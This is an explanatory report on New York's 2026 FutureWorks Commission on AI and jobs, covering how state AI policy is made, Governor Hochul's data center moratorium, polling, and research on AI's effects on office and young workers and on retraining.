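# New York's September 2026 meeting on AI policy recommendations, and the measures before the state

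## How New York turns an AI proposal into policy

On 29 September 2026, Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, held a meeting on how artificial intelligence is affecting the state. Her FutureWorks Commission, a 20-person panel she appointed that year, was then preparing recommendations on how New York should respond to AI's effect on work. The recommendations are due by the end of the year, in time for Hochul's State of the State, the annual January address in which the governor sets out her plans for the year.

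The commission can only advise. Governor Hochul could put some kinds of recommendations into force within days by her own order. Others would need a vote of the legislature and might not become law until the end of 2027. The legislature had already passed several other AI bills by June 2026, and the governor has been deciding since then which to sign.

### Who holds which power

New York's legislature has two houses, a 150-member Assembly and a 63-member Senate, and Democrats control both. A bill must pass each house in the same form before it goes to the governor, who can sign it or veto it. She cannot edit it. (Spending bills are a partial exception, since she can strike out single items that the legislature has added.)

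State agencies carry out the laws, and most of their heads answer to the governor. The Department of Labor receives employers' notices of large layoffs, the Department of Environmental Conservation issues environmental permits, and the Department of Public Service staffs the commission that regulates utilities. An agency's powers come from statutes, so a governor who wants an agency to do something new must find an existing law that allows it or persuade the legislature to pass a new one.

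The state comptroller is outside this chain of command and is elected separately. Siena Research Institute's *The Siena Poll* (2026), taken in September, had separate questions on the governor's race and the comptroller's race between the Democrat Tom DiNapoli and the Republican Joseph Hernandez. The comptroller audits state agencies, manages the state pension fund and publishes research on the economy. The comptroller cannot make AI policy but can publish figures that embarrass a governor. The attorney general, who enforces many state laws in court, is also elected separately.

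### The year in Albany

The governor gives her address in January and usually proposes a budget within a couple of weeks, though in the year after a governor's election she has until 1 February under the state constitution. The legislature is supposed to pass a budget by 1 April but often misses that date. In 2026 it passed the budget only in the last weeks of a session that ended in early June.

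In the long second half of the process, the governor works through the bills the legislature has passed. The 2026 session produced more than 750, and Hochul had signed a little over 175 of them by 2 September, according to Newsday. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*, a law firm's note to clients, explains how the rest can wait so long. The governor has ten days to act once a bill reaches her, but her office and the legislature commonly agree on when to deliver it. Hochul's staff request bills in batches and tend to leave the contested ones until late in the year.

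Hochul often acts on AI bills late in the year. In December 2025 she signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025), dated December 22, describes her signing a group of bills on AI and social media and rejecting one on the privacy of health data. According to Clark's *Full list* (2026), she finished a batch of 61 bills in November 2026, signing 40 and vetoing 21. The vetoes were her first of the year and came more than five months after the session ended.

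Much of the bargaining in these months is over chapter amendments. Because the governor cannot change a bill's text, she negotiates with its sponsors over the changes she needs in order to sign it. If they agree, she signs the bill as it stands and the legislature passes the changes in its next session. Clark counted at least five such deals in the November batch. The text of a New York law in the weeks after signing may therefore be text that both sides have already agreed to replace. Sponsors plan for these changes. During debate on the data center bill discussed below, its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, acknowledged that she expected chapter amendments.

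The legislature can override a veto with the votes of two thirds of the members elected to each house, or 100 in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate. It almost never tries, probably in part because late vetoes arrive when members have gone home. Every second year, including 2026, unfinished bills lapse on 31 December and sponsors must start again with a new legislature. Members of the governor's own party also have other bills awaiting her decision. Passing by a wide margin in June therefore does little to protect a bill from a veto. In November, Hochul vetoed a bill requiring warnings that AI output may be inaccurate, although it had passed almost unanimously (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

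### Executive order, agency policy and the budget

Besides an ordinary bill, three routes are open for the commission's advice.

The quickest route is an executive order, a written instruction from the governor to the agencies she controls. It needs no vote and can take effect the day she signs it. Hochul can use an order to commission a study, set up a working group, change how the state itself uses AI, or tell an agency how to use a power it already has. She cannot use one to create a tax, repeal a statute or impose a wholly new duty on private companies. For example, ending data centers' sales-tax breaks would require the legislature to act, according to the Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*.

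Agency policy is slower and can go into more detail. A department can revise its forms, guidance and enforcement priorities without legislative approval. It can also write binding regulations, after public notice and comment, where a statute gives it the authority. Courts decide how far that authority extends. In 1987 New York's highest court struck down a state health council's indoor smoking restrictions because it judged that the legislature should have made that choice. An agency that tried to regulate AI at work under a general labor statute could expect a lawsuit on similar grounds.

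The legislature must approve the budget, but the governor has her strongest bargaining position there. She drafts the budget bills. The legislature may cut her spending items or add separate ones, but it may not rewrite the conditions she attaches to the money. Governors use this advantage to advance policies that have little to do with spending. The budget is also the usual place for retraining grants, tax credits and new taxes. If the commission recommends a program that costs money, it would usually go in the budget too, with a decision in the spring of 2027 if the legislature keeps to its timetable.

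Even in the budget, Hochul does not always get what she proposes. Her 2026 budget proposal would have required clear labels on all AI-generated content and banned deceptive political AI content. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* lists the proposal among the measures that did not make the final version.

### The pause on large data centers

New York's fastest recent action on AI was an executive order about electricity and water. Data centers, which house the servers that train and run AI models, use a lot of both. Hochul had been talking about protecting New Yorkers from the effects of data centers since her January 2026 address, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a July press release that criticized her for having "not yet taken real action".

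On 4 June 2026, in the final hours of its session, the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports votes of 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, both just above the number needed to override a veto. A week later, Hochul sympathized with people worried about their utility bills but would not promise to sign or veto the bill, according to BTPM's *Hochul* (2026), a report from public radio in Buffalo.

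On 14 July, 40 days after the vote, Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 at an event in Brooklyn, making New York the first state with a statewide pause of this kind. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), another law firm's client note, explains how the order works. Large data centers typically need permits from the Department of Environmental Conservation. Hochul told the department to stop processing applications for any permit it has discretion to refuse for building or expanding a data center able to draw 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. Applications that the department had declared complete before 14 July can go ahead, as can local government permits and routine state approvals that involve no discretion. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

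News reports and Hochul describe the pause as lasting about a year. But according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the Department of Public Service completes a statewide study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and surrounding communities.

Hochul's stated reasons for the moratorium were higher utility bills, strained water supplies and noise, according to *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026). The order also cites developers' requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, more than 8 of them in 2025 alone. That is more than a third of what the whole state draws on a hot summer afternoon. Many projects that request a connection are never built, so the figure is a better measure of how fast interest grew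 than of future demand.

The order is considerably narrower than the bill, chiefly because the bill would set permanent rules as well as a pause.

| | Executive Order No. 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest project paused | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Length of pause | Until the state finishes its environmental study | One year |
| Paying for the grid | Department of Public Service to consider upfront contributions from data centers | Large data centers bear all the costs they cause, under separate rates in force by June 2030 |
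| Renewable power | Department to consider making data centers fund clean generation or storage | 33% from 2030, 66% from 2035 and 90% from 2040, for sites of 5 megawatts or more |
| Status on 6 December 2026 | In effect since 14 July | Passed on 4 June; no announced signature or veto |

The column for the order uses the word "consider" twice, and an order can require little more than consideration of these points. Hochul could freeze permits overnight because the permits already existed and the department that issues them reports to her. Utility regulators and the legislature decide who pays for new power lines. An order on AI and jobs would face the same limit, because a company needs no state permit to replace a clerk with software, so a governor has nothing comparable to withhold.

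Accounts differ on whether the order settled the matter. Phillips Lytle's *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above* (2026) says the order came out of talks between Governor Hochul and the legislature after the bill passed. If so, the talks did not satisfy everyone. Newsday reported that at the start of September lawmakers were still pressing Hochul to sign the bill and were touring possible data center sites to build support. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* described a veto by the end of the year as likely. That forecast is reasonable, but signing the bill with heavy chapter amendments would also fit Hochul's habits.

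### What New Yorkers told pollsters

New Yorkers are divided about AI in general but less divided about data centers. Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 810 state residents, taken from 3 to 14 March 2026. In it, 43% said the disadvantages of AI are too great, 37% said the advantages outweigh the disadvantages, and 19% were unsure. Given the margin of error of 3.6 points, that is close to an even split. Answers barely varied by age but varied widely by chatbot use. Among people who use chatbots at least weekly, 26% thought the disadvantages too great, compared with 63% of those who never use them. The poll cannot show whether using AI makes people view it more favorably or whether skeptics avoid using it.

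Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll* (2026) covered 1,120 registered voters between 17 and 23 June, after the bill had passed and before Hochul signed her order. Asked whether a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers would be good or bad for New York, 46% said good, 21% said bad, and the remaining third were in the middle or had no opinion. Democrats favored it by 53% to 16% and Republicans by 40% to 27%. Support was nearly identical in New York City, its suburbs and upstate, but higher among members of union households (58%) than among other voters (42%).

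Neither survey's published results include a question about losing work to AI, the commission's subject, so they are weak evidence of what voters want from the commission. In the June poll, 53% of voters chose the cost of living as their top issue from a list of six that did not include AI. Hochul, who was facing re-election, had good reason to present a data center order as a way to hold down electricity bills, and her campaign advertisements later featured the moratorium alongside free school meals and energy rebate checks.

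Governor Hochul won on 3 November 2026, beating the Republican Bruce Blakeman by about 20 percentage points, or 1.2 million votes (Campbell, 2026, *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters*).

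## The 29 September meeting and the commission behind it

Governor Hochul met her FutureWorks Commission on Tuesday 29 September 2026, three months before its advice was due. The commission had no finished proposals, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York AI workforce panel to recommend policies by December* (2026). Members were still working through a list of topics.

CBS News and the public radio station WAMC almost certainly covered the same meeting, though they described it differently. CBS News' *New York's top leaders brainstorm AI policy recommendations* (2026) describes a meeting the governor held about AI's impact on the state. Browne (2026), in WAMC's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, reports that Hochul met her "FutureMeet Commission" about the state's workforce. "FutureMeet" looks like a slip for FutureWorks. CBS News and Fingerlakes1.com both date the meeting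 to Tuesday, 29 September, and Browne's report came out three days later.

It is unclear how many of the 20 members attended. Hochul named the three co-chairs in her remarks, but that does not confirm that all three were present. Fingerlakes1.com lists the topics before the commission but does not attribute any idea to a particular member.

Members are looking at which jobs and which parts of the state AI is affecting, and at how New York could track the changes. Their topics also include training and job placement for people whose work changes, better job quality, help for small businesses, the social safety net and economic growth. Hochul acknowledged that there is much the state does not yet know about AI's effect on workers. She described four tasks: finding out what AI is doing to jobs, helping people train or retrain, making sure the safety net can adapt, and seeing that New Yorkers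 share in the gains.

Some of these tasks would be much easier to act on than others. Hochul could begin some of the measuring herself with the layoff notices the Department of Labor already receives, but collecting new information from companies would take a statute. Federal and state laws set who can collect unemployment benefits and for how long, so a more flexible safety net would probably need a vote of the state legislature too. The fourth task is the vaguest, and could cover anything from free AI classes to grants for corner shops.

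Neither the list of topics nor Hochul's four tasks mentions limiting or taxing the replacement of workers. The commission could still recommend such a measure, and the term "job quality" is broad enough to cover many things. But the governor's description of the commission's work is mostly about helping people adapt to AI, with little about slowing its adoption.

Hochul also cited steps New York had already taken on AI, including the RAISE Act and the pause on permits for large data centers. She announced that the state had finished a Community Investment Framework, which is meant to guide local governments when they negotiate with data center developers.

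### What Hochul asked the commission to do

Hochul launched the commission on 19 March 2026 at a breakfast held by the Association for a Better New York, a civic group with many business members. She said that if AI was going to remake the world economy, "New York must be on the front lines", according to City & State's *Hochul, DiNapoli want more information on AI’s threat and benefits* (2026). The panel would bring together AI experts, the technology industry, workers' advocates and business leaders. Its proposals were meant to encourage innovation while protecting employees from automation.

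Billionaires.Africa's *Fortune 500 CEO Thasunda Brown Duckett co-chairs New York's new AI workforce* (2026) describes the commission's two formal tasks. The first is to identify ways to monitor AI's effect on employment in real time. The second is to recommend government policies, and steps for private companies, that would give workers and small businesses a share of AI's benefits as well as its costs.

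Official job statistics are not enough for the monitoring, because they arrive weeks or months late and do not record whether software took over a laid-off worker's tasks. A state that wants to retrain people before they lose their jobs needs to know which jobs are disappearing, and companies hold most of that information. A few weeks before the launch, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli wrote to 100 companies asking for some of it. The commission can recommend ways to collect such data but cannot require companies to provide it.

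The commission's charge also includes recommending voluntary steps for companies. These would not require a legislative vote or an order from the governor. Because they would not be binding, their value would depend on whether large employers had agreed to them beforehand.

### The members

Hochul announced the members on Monday 18 May, 60 days after the launch. *Cornell labor expert tapped for New York commission on AI* (2026), published on 17 June, wrongly dates the commission's announcement to "earlier this month". Billionaires.Africa had reported the membership on 19 May.

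There are three co-chairs:

- Tom Perez was U.S. Secretary of Labor under President Obama, and so ran the department that enforces federal wage and hour law.
- Thasunda Brown Duckett is the chief executive of TIAA, a retirement and investment company with about $1.3 trillion under management and more than five million clients, many of them teachers and researchers. She previously ran JPMorgan Chase's consumer bank, which had 50,000 employees.
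- Molly Kinder was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, when Hochul appointed her. She was leading a multi-year research project there on AI's impact on work.

Duckett's background is probably the most unusual for a panel on protecting workers. Banking and finance employ many of the office workers whose tasks AI can do, and as an executive from that industry, she knows how companies make staffing decisions. A panel without employers would also struggle to judge what employers will accept. But she runs a company that could save money by automating some of its work, which doesn't disqualify her but is a reason to look at how the commission handles proposals that would cost employers money.

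A fourth member is Alexander Colvin, dean of Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, where researchers are studying where companies are deploying AI and how businesses and employees can adapt. Colvin compares AI to the industrial revolution's shift from farm to factory, saying "jobs won't necessarily go away, but they will shift". That earlier shift took generations, however, and many of the people who lost farm work did not get the good factory jobs. Colvin also said workers should have protection from the downsides of AI.

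Fingerlakes1.com and Billionaires.Africa describe the remaining 16 members as coming from labor, business, technology, education, research and workforce development, but do not give the number of seats for each group. The split between unions and employers could matter a good deal, because training grants appeal to both, but they would disagree about a duty to report or limit layoffs.

### Listening sessions and a short timetable

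Hochul set no deadline when she launched the commission. By June, it was due to hold its first meeting in late July and make recommendations by the end of the year, according to *Cornell labor expert tapped for New York commission on AI*. It is unclear whether the July meeting took place. If it did, it came more than four months after the launch and about five months before the recommendations were due.

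On 19 August, Governor Hochul held a roundtable in New York City with women whose jobs AI was reshaping or might reshape, many of them in clerical work. Allwork.Space's *New York Zeroes In On Workers Most Vulnerable To AI Job Disruption* (2026) describes it as the second such session. The first, which she said took place "a few months ago", was with New Yorkers who had lost technology jobs to AI. By the end of September, the commission had also heard from unions and other groups around the state.

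These sessions are useful for learning how AI changes jobs in practice, including which tasks it takes over first, and what help people want afterwards. They are a poor guide to how many New Yorkers are affected, because a roundtable of people who lost their jobs to AI excludes, by design, anyone whose job AI made easier.

News reports give different deadlines for the commission's recommendations. Newsday wrote that the commission aimed to have them ready "by the fall", in time for Hochul to use them in January. The June plan gave the end of the year, which is the more reliable date because Fingerlakes1.com repeated it after the September meeting, when the commission still had no final recommendations.

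The end of the year is late for a panel that wants to influence the state budget. State agencies normally submit their spending requests in the fall, and Hochul must present her budget by 1 February 2027. If she first heard about a costly program in the last week of December, her administration would have about a month to estimate its cost, choose an agency to run it and write it into the budget bills. Her staff will probably see drafts well before then, so the published report may contain little that is new to her, and her administration may make some funding decisions before the public sees any recommendations.

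### Will the advice go anywhere?

Tech:NYC (2026), a group that represents technology companies in New York, welcomed the commission on the day of the launch. It praised Hochul's record on AI and said it was "encouraged" by an effort to bring government, business, researchers and labor together. The commission was easy to support because it had no members or proposals yet, and an industry facing possible regulation has good reason to prefer a panel on which it has seats.

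City & State was more doubtful, warning that governors like to announce expert commissions whose work arrives late or has no effect. Hochul replied that she did not set up commissions just to check a box. She said this one would produce "real, tangible recommendations that we can then implement", whether by executive order, by policy or in the next budget.

Her own record supports both views. The warning in City & State was based on the Commission on the Future of Health Care, which Hochul promised in her 2023 State of the State address. Observer-Review's *State launches commission on healthcare* describes a 13-member advisory body formed to make "evidence-based and strategic recommendations" for the state's health system. The health economist Sherry Glied chaired it, and its recommendations were due by the end of 2024. It still had not released its report in March 2026, although the Times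 Union newspaper had previewed some possible recommendations in June 2025.

The Emerging Technology Advisory Board, an earlier panel on AI, did better. Its co-chairs were Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, and Tarika Barrett, the head of the nonprofit Girls Who Code. The board spent its first six months on recommendations with a single aim, to "Elevate New York as an AI leader" (New York State Emerging Technology Advisory Board, 2024). After its report came out, the state set up programs to train people for jobs that use AI, fund AI startups, help small businesses adopt AI and track its possible effects on the workforce.

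The board is in some ways the better precedent for FutureWorks, because its subject is closer and it also reported in December, just before a State of the State address. It pointed to the gap that FutureWorks is now supposed to fill. In their opening letter, the co-chairs acknowledged uncertainty about how far and how fast AI would spread and how it would affect the workforce, and urged the state to reassess its approach often.

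But the board had the easier task of recommending ways to help an industry grow, and few people in Albany object to training courses or money for startups. Hochul already wanted to make New York a center for AI, so she may have funded some of those programs without the board's advice. The health commission faced a system in which hospitals, insurers, unions and patients compete for the same money, and almost any serious change would leave one of them worse off. That is a plausible reason for the delay, though Hochul's administration may have had others.

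FutureWorks' work on training, help for small businesses and better data resembles what the earlier board proposed, and these measures seem the likeliest to appear in the budget. Changes to unemployment benefits or new duties for employers would leave some people or businesses worse off and might well stall. Two earlier panels are limited evidence, but they suggest that the commission could meet its deadline and see several of its recommendations funded without resolving the hardest questions about displacement.

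### Hochul's plans for January

The commission had not published its recommendations by 6 December 2026, as far as news coverage shows. Its deadline was the end of December.

Hochul had by then started to describe the AI section of her January address anyway. *Hochul eyes AI in her 2027 policy agenda* (Clark, 2026) reports that she said she was planning a package of AI proposals on 24 November, at a Harlem store where she signed a ban on toys containing AI chatbots. Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, also took her remarks as a sign that she did not intend to ease off.

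*Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) gives the fullest description. Hochul said she would set out new safety standards aimed at the dangers of the most advanced AI models, put independent experts inside AI companies to check that the companies follow the rules, and insist that humans remain in control of the technology.

The first idea roughly resembles bank supervision. Federal regulators assign examiners full-time to the largest banks, where they can read internal documents and question staff without waiting for something to go wrong. Experts placed in AI companies could catch problems that a company would leave out of its own reports. Much would depend on details that Hughes does not give, such as who would choose and pay the experts, and whether they could stop a company from releasing a model or only report what they found. Hochul would need the legislature's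 help to make private companies admit outside inspectors.

"Humans in control" could mean only that a person must always be able to shut an AI system down. It could also mean, more broadly, that a person must approve certain decisions. If those included hiring and firing, the requirement would overlap with the commission's work.

As Hughes reports them, though, the plans are about safety and do not mention jobs. Hochul could announce them without waiting for the commission, since model safety was never part of its charge. What she would propose for workers was still open in early December.

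## Office workers and the case for retraining

At the roundtable on 19 August 2026, women from around the state told Governor Hochul that companies were using AI to screen job applicants and to justify layoffs, as LaMantia reported in *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women* (2026). Hochul said women hold about 84% of New York's administrative jobs, so they would suffer most if AI eliminated those jobs. She plans to help workers use AI in their current jobs or train for work that AI is less likely to take over, such as health care.

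How well that plan would work depends on how office jobs disappear, and on how much retraining has helped people in the past.

### What the workers said

Petra Cruz, an administrative assistant at a women's center in Washington Heights, told the governor that a robot could not comfort a domestic violence victim who arrived at her office in tears. Lynn Brooks, who processes claims for the health insurer Highmark in western New York, made a similar point about callers who have just learned they have cancer. "AI is a tool. I see the need for it," she said, according to Axios' *Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* (2026), but she did not want it to replace her team.

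Cruz and Brooks are probably right about those conversations. But a team can shrink even if people keep the hardest part of its work. If half of an insurer's calls were about routine claims and software answered them, the company could handle the cancer calls with far fewer employees.

Brooks also asked for a law on how employers introduce AI and a duty on them to negotiate with unions over its effects, according to OPEIU Local 153's *Local 153 Executive Board Member, Lynn Brooks, meets with Governor Kathy Hochul* (2026), her union's account of the day. Hochul's plan leaves out both. New York would struggle to impose a duty to negotiate on private companies, because federal law governs their bargaining with unions.

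Molly Kinder, one of the FutureWorks Commission's co-chairs, argued that this kind of job loss could be hard to notice. Office jobs might disappear one or two at a time, she said, whereas a factory closure puts hundreds of people in one town out of work on the same day. For example, when an assistant retires, her manager might buy software instead of hiring a replacement. Kinder added that the work pays middle-class wages and that the women who do it have "fewer cushions" to fall back on if AI spreads quickly.

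If she is right, the state would have trouble finding the people it wants to retrain. After a factory closes, officials can set up a training office nearby and invite everyone who worked there. They would have no list of several thousand clerks who each left a different office.

### The state's projection

LaMantia reports that the state Department of Labor expects a decline of 7,100 "job openings" a year in office and administrative occupations through 2034, or 0.6% a year. The figure almost certainly counts jobs rather than openings. An occupation can have many openings while it shrinks, because people keep retiring and changing careers.

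If 7,100 is 0.6% of the total, the total is about 1.18 million. ConcourseNY's *Office and Administrative Support Occupations*, a page on an independent careers site that uses state data, lists 1,157,710 office workers in New York and about 160,000 openings a year. The implied total is therefore close to the number of jobs and far above the number of openings. The mix-up may come from the department's labels. According to the column definitions on Open Data Network, the state's projections split annual openings into those from growth and those from replacing people who leave. When an occupation shrinks, the "growth" figure is negative, and a reader could easily mistake it for a fall in openings.

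Over ten years, the loss would come to about 71,000 jobs, or 6% of the total. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts a smaller percentage decline nationally. It expects office and administrative support to lose 761,900 jobs, or 3.9%, between 2024 and 2034, the largest percentage fall of the 22 major occupational groups.

Employers could cut 7,100 jobs a year without dismissing anyone by leaving unfilled roughly one in 20 of the approximately 160,000 openings each year. Some would lay people off anyway, but these figures support Kinder's view that much of the job loss could happen quietly.

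Long Island has about 169,000 of these jobs, 13% of its total employment. The department expects them to grow by 0.3% a year through 2032, or about 500 jobs a year. LaMantia calls this "a brighter picture" than the statewide one, but the two forecasts end in different years and probably come from different editions. ConcourseNY still shows a statewide projection to 2032, and that edition projects 9.6% growth in office jobs across New York, a stronger outlook than Long Island's.

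The change from 9.6% growth to a 6% decline is large for two editions whose end dates are two years apart. More pessimism about AI could explain some of it. The starting year probably matters too, because some offices were still rehiring after the pandemic in 2022, and the later edition doesn't count growth that happened before its starting year. Planners should treat the 7,100 figure as a rough guide.

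It could also be too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will change the economy at its historical pace and acknowledges that its methods "are not designed to account for rapid change". State forecasters generally build on the federal numbers, so New York's projection probably has the same limitation. AI systems have improved fast enough since 2024 that the assumption looks cautious.

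### Exposure and displacement

Much of the research on AI and jobs starts from a measure called exposure, which estimates how much of a job AI could do or speed up. A job with high exposure will not necessarily disappear.

The most widely used version comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who divided occupations into tasks and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, rate each one. A task gets full weight if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, half weight if saving that much time would need extra software, and no weight otherwise (Meng and Chen, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If a clerk has ten equally important tasks, of which four get full weight and two get half weight, the job's exposure is five out of ten, or 50%.

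The clerk might still keep her job. Her employer could use the time saved to do more work, or keep her for the half of the job that AI can't speed up. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment depending on how much more of the work customers want once it gets cheaper. The score also doesn't account for cost, regulation or whether customers will accept a machine.

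The federal projections show how far similar jobs can diverge:

| Occupation | U.S. jobs in 2024 | Projected change by 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,814,000 | −5.5% |
| Legal secretaries and administrative assistants | 156,300 | −5.8% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 356,100 | −5.1% |
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 1,944,000 | −1.6% |
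| Billing and posting clerks | 429,800 | −0.4% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 850,000 | +4.2% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to make medical secretaries faster at billing and claims, which are among the most routine parts of the job. It still expects their employment to grow because an aging population needs more care. Legal secretaries do broadly similar work, but without the same growth in demand.

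Other researchers measure what people use AI for. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on which work tasks people bring to its Claude models, and separates conversations in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it. This data measures displacement more closely than a theoretical score does, but it covers only one company's users, and a worker who hands a task to Claude may move on to the next task rather than lose their job.

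### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from payroll data from ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million employees each month at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

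There was no broad loss of jobs in the sample. Total employment rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

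Most of the shortfall came from companies hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left or lost their jobs. The shortfall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI as an aid.

Kinder told News 12, in *Gov. Hochul launches feedback sessions for workers impacted by AI* (2026), that "national data already shows a lowering in employment". The ADP figures support the narrower claim that employment has fallen among the youngest workers in exposed jobs. They do not show large job losses among experienced office workers. Brooks has belonged to her union for 23 years, so for now she is in the better protected group. Someone in their early twenties who wants a job like hers may be at greater risk.

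Retraining, Hochul's remedy, usually begins when someone loses a job, so it tends to miss people whom no company hired in the first place. They won't appear in layoff notices either. The AI Labor Information Act, a bill that would make employers report each year how AI affected their workforce, might help the state see more of this problem.

### How much of the gap is AI's doing?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the shortfall. Rising interest rates hit some of the same industries, and technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. But the shortfall remains when they exclude technology companies and computer jobs, and when they adjust for interest rates and remote work. It also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

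But the gap shrinks when they adjust for how much education each occupation requires. That might mean college graduates are having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI is best at what colleges teach. Their sample also overrepresents large companies and exposed jobs, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates adjusting for each company's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method.

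Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in public data. They used state employment records by industry through 2025 to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, and exposed industries with others. Employment of young workers in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to the other groups. The fall was about 12% in a national household survey that ran to September 2026, with slightly different age bands. But when they gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month in the survey, the estimate dropped to about 2% and could easily have been due to chance.

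In the same comparison for the periods around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, before ChatGPT existed, the relative declines were about 15% and 18%, almost the same as the recent one. It seems that young office workers often do badly when employers become cautious. In both earlier periods, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, while recently their employment has held steady or grown slightly. This could be because AI is doing the work of beginners while experienced people keep their jobs, or because employers have simply stopped hiring.

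Research from other countries mostly points to smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including office clerks and customer support staff, by linking workers' answers about chatbots to official records of pay and hours. Using data through 2024, they ruled out average changes in earnings or hours of more than about 2%. Their newer work, according to Meng and Chen, found no early-career decline specific to workplaces that had adopted AI. In France, young workers in exposed jobs were less likely to be hired but also less likely to have their contracts ended.

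Employers around New York have reported few layoffs because of AI. In a survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in September 2025, 40% of service companies in the region used AI, but only about 1% had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months. Another 13% expected to do so in the next six months. More had retrained staff than had laid anyone off. Those answers are more than a year old, and employers may prefer not to admit in a survey that they replaced people with software.

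AI has probably reduced hiring of young people into some jobs exposed to it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence that it has already displaced many experienced office workers is weak. Most of these studies describe companies using AI systems much less capable than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence about what has happened than about the next few years.

### Who would find it hardest to move

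In January 2026, Sam Manning, Tomás Aguirre and colleagues published research with Brookings, where Kinder then worked, into which American workers could recover from losing a job to AI. They combined workers' exposure to AI with their savings, their age, how well their skills transfer, and how many jobs are nearby.

Most of the workers exposed to AI were fairly well placed to adapt. Software developers and financial managers, for example, tend to have savings and skills that other employers want. But about 6.1 million people, around 4% of the workforce, were both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Many had clerical jobs, and 86% were women.

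The research gives some support to Kinder's point about "cushions". But it measures workers' circumstances and does not follow them after a layoff, so it cannot show that these workers would take longer to find a job. It suggests that if New York has limited money for retraining, an older secretary in a small upstate town should have priority over a laid-off programmer in Manhattan.

### Learning to use AI, or moving to health care

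Hochul's plan would keep some workers in their jobs by teaching them to use AI. The state has piloted AI training with more than 1,200 of its own employees at eight agencies.

Such training can make people better at their work. When a software company gave an AI assistant to some of its roughly 5,000 customer support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that the agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most. That is a good reason for any one agent to learn the tool, but a company with the same number of problems to resolve now needs fewer agents.

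Moving to health care avoids that problem because demand there is growing. Hoodline's *From Buffalo To Brooklyn, New York Becomes A Service Job State* (2026) cites a state projection that health care and social assistance will grow by 27.8% between 2022 and 2032, adding more than half a million jobs. That is about seven times the number of office jobs the state expects to lose over a decade.

Many of these jobs, however, are a poor match for former office workers. ConcourseNY lists nurse practitioners and physician assistants as the fastest-growing occupations in New York City, with projected growth of 61% and 54%. Both normally require a master's degree, and together they have fewer than 1,600 openings a year in the city. Home health and personal care aides need far less training and held more than 566,000 jobs statewide in 2023. But many health support jobs pay less than the state's median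 wage, while the median office worker earns $51,771. A bookkeeper who becomes an aide would probably earn less and do more physically demanding work.

The better options are in between. Nationally, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow by 7.1% for medical records specialists and 23.2% for medical and health services managers. Secretaries already have many of the skills for medical records work, and those with a bachelor's degree might eventually manage a clinic. But hospitals are also adopting AI for records and billing, so the state could pay to retrain people for an occupation that later shrinks too.

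### What trials of retraining have found

Economists have tested job training in large experiments, in which a lottery decides who gets a place. The results vary a lot by program.

The most successful retraining programs prepare people for jobs in one industry whose employers are already hiring. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several of these programs in 2022 and found that they raised earnings by between 12% and 34% after training. Participants earned more mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations, and partly because more of them found work. One of the providers, Per Scholas, trains New Yorkers for technology jobs from its base in the Bronx.

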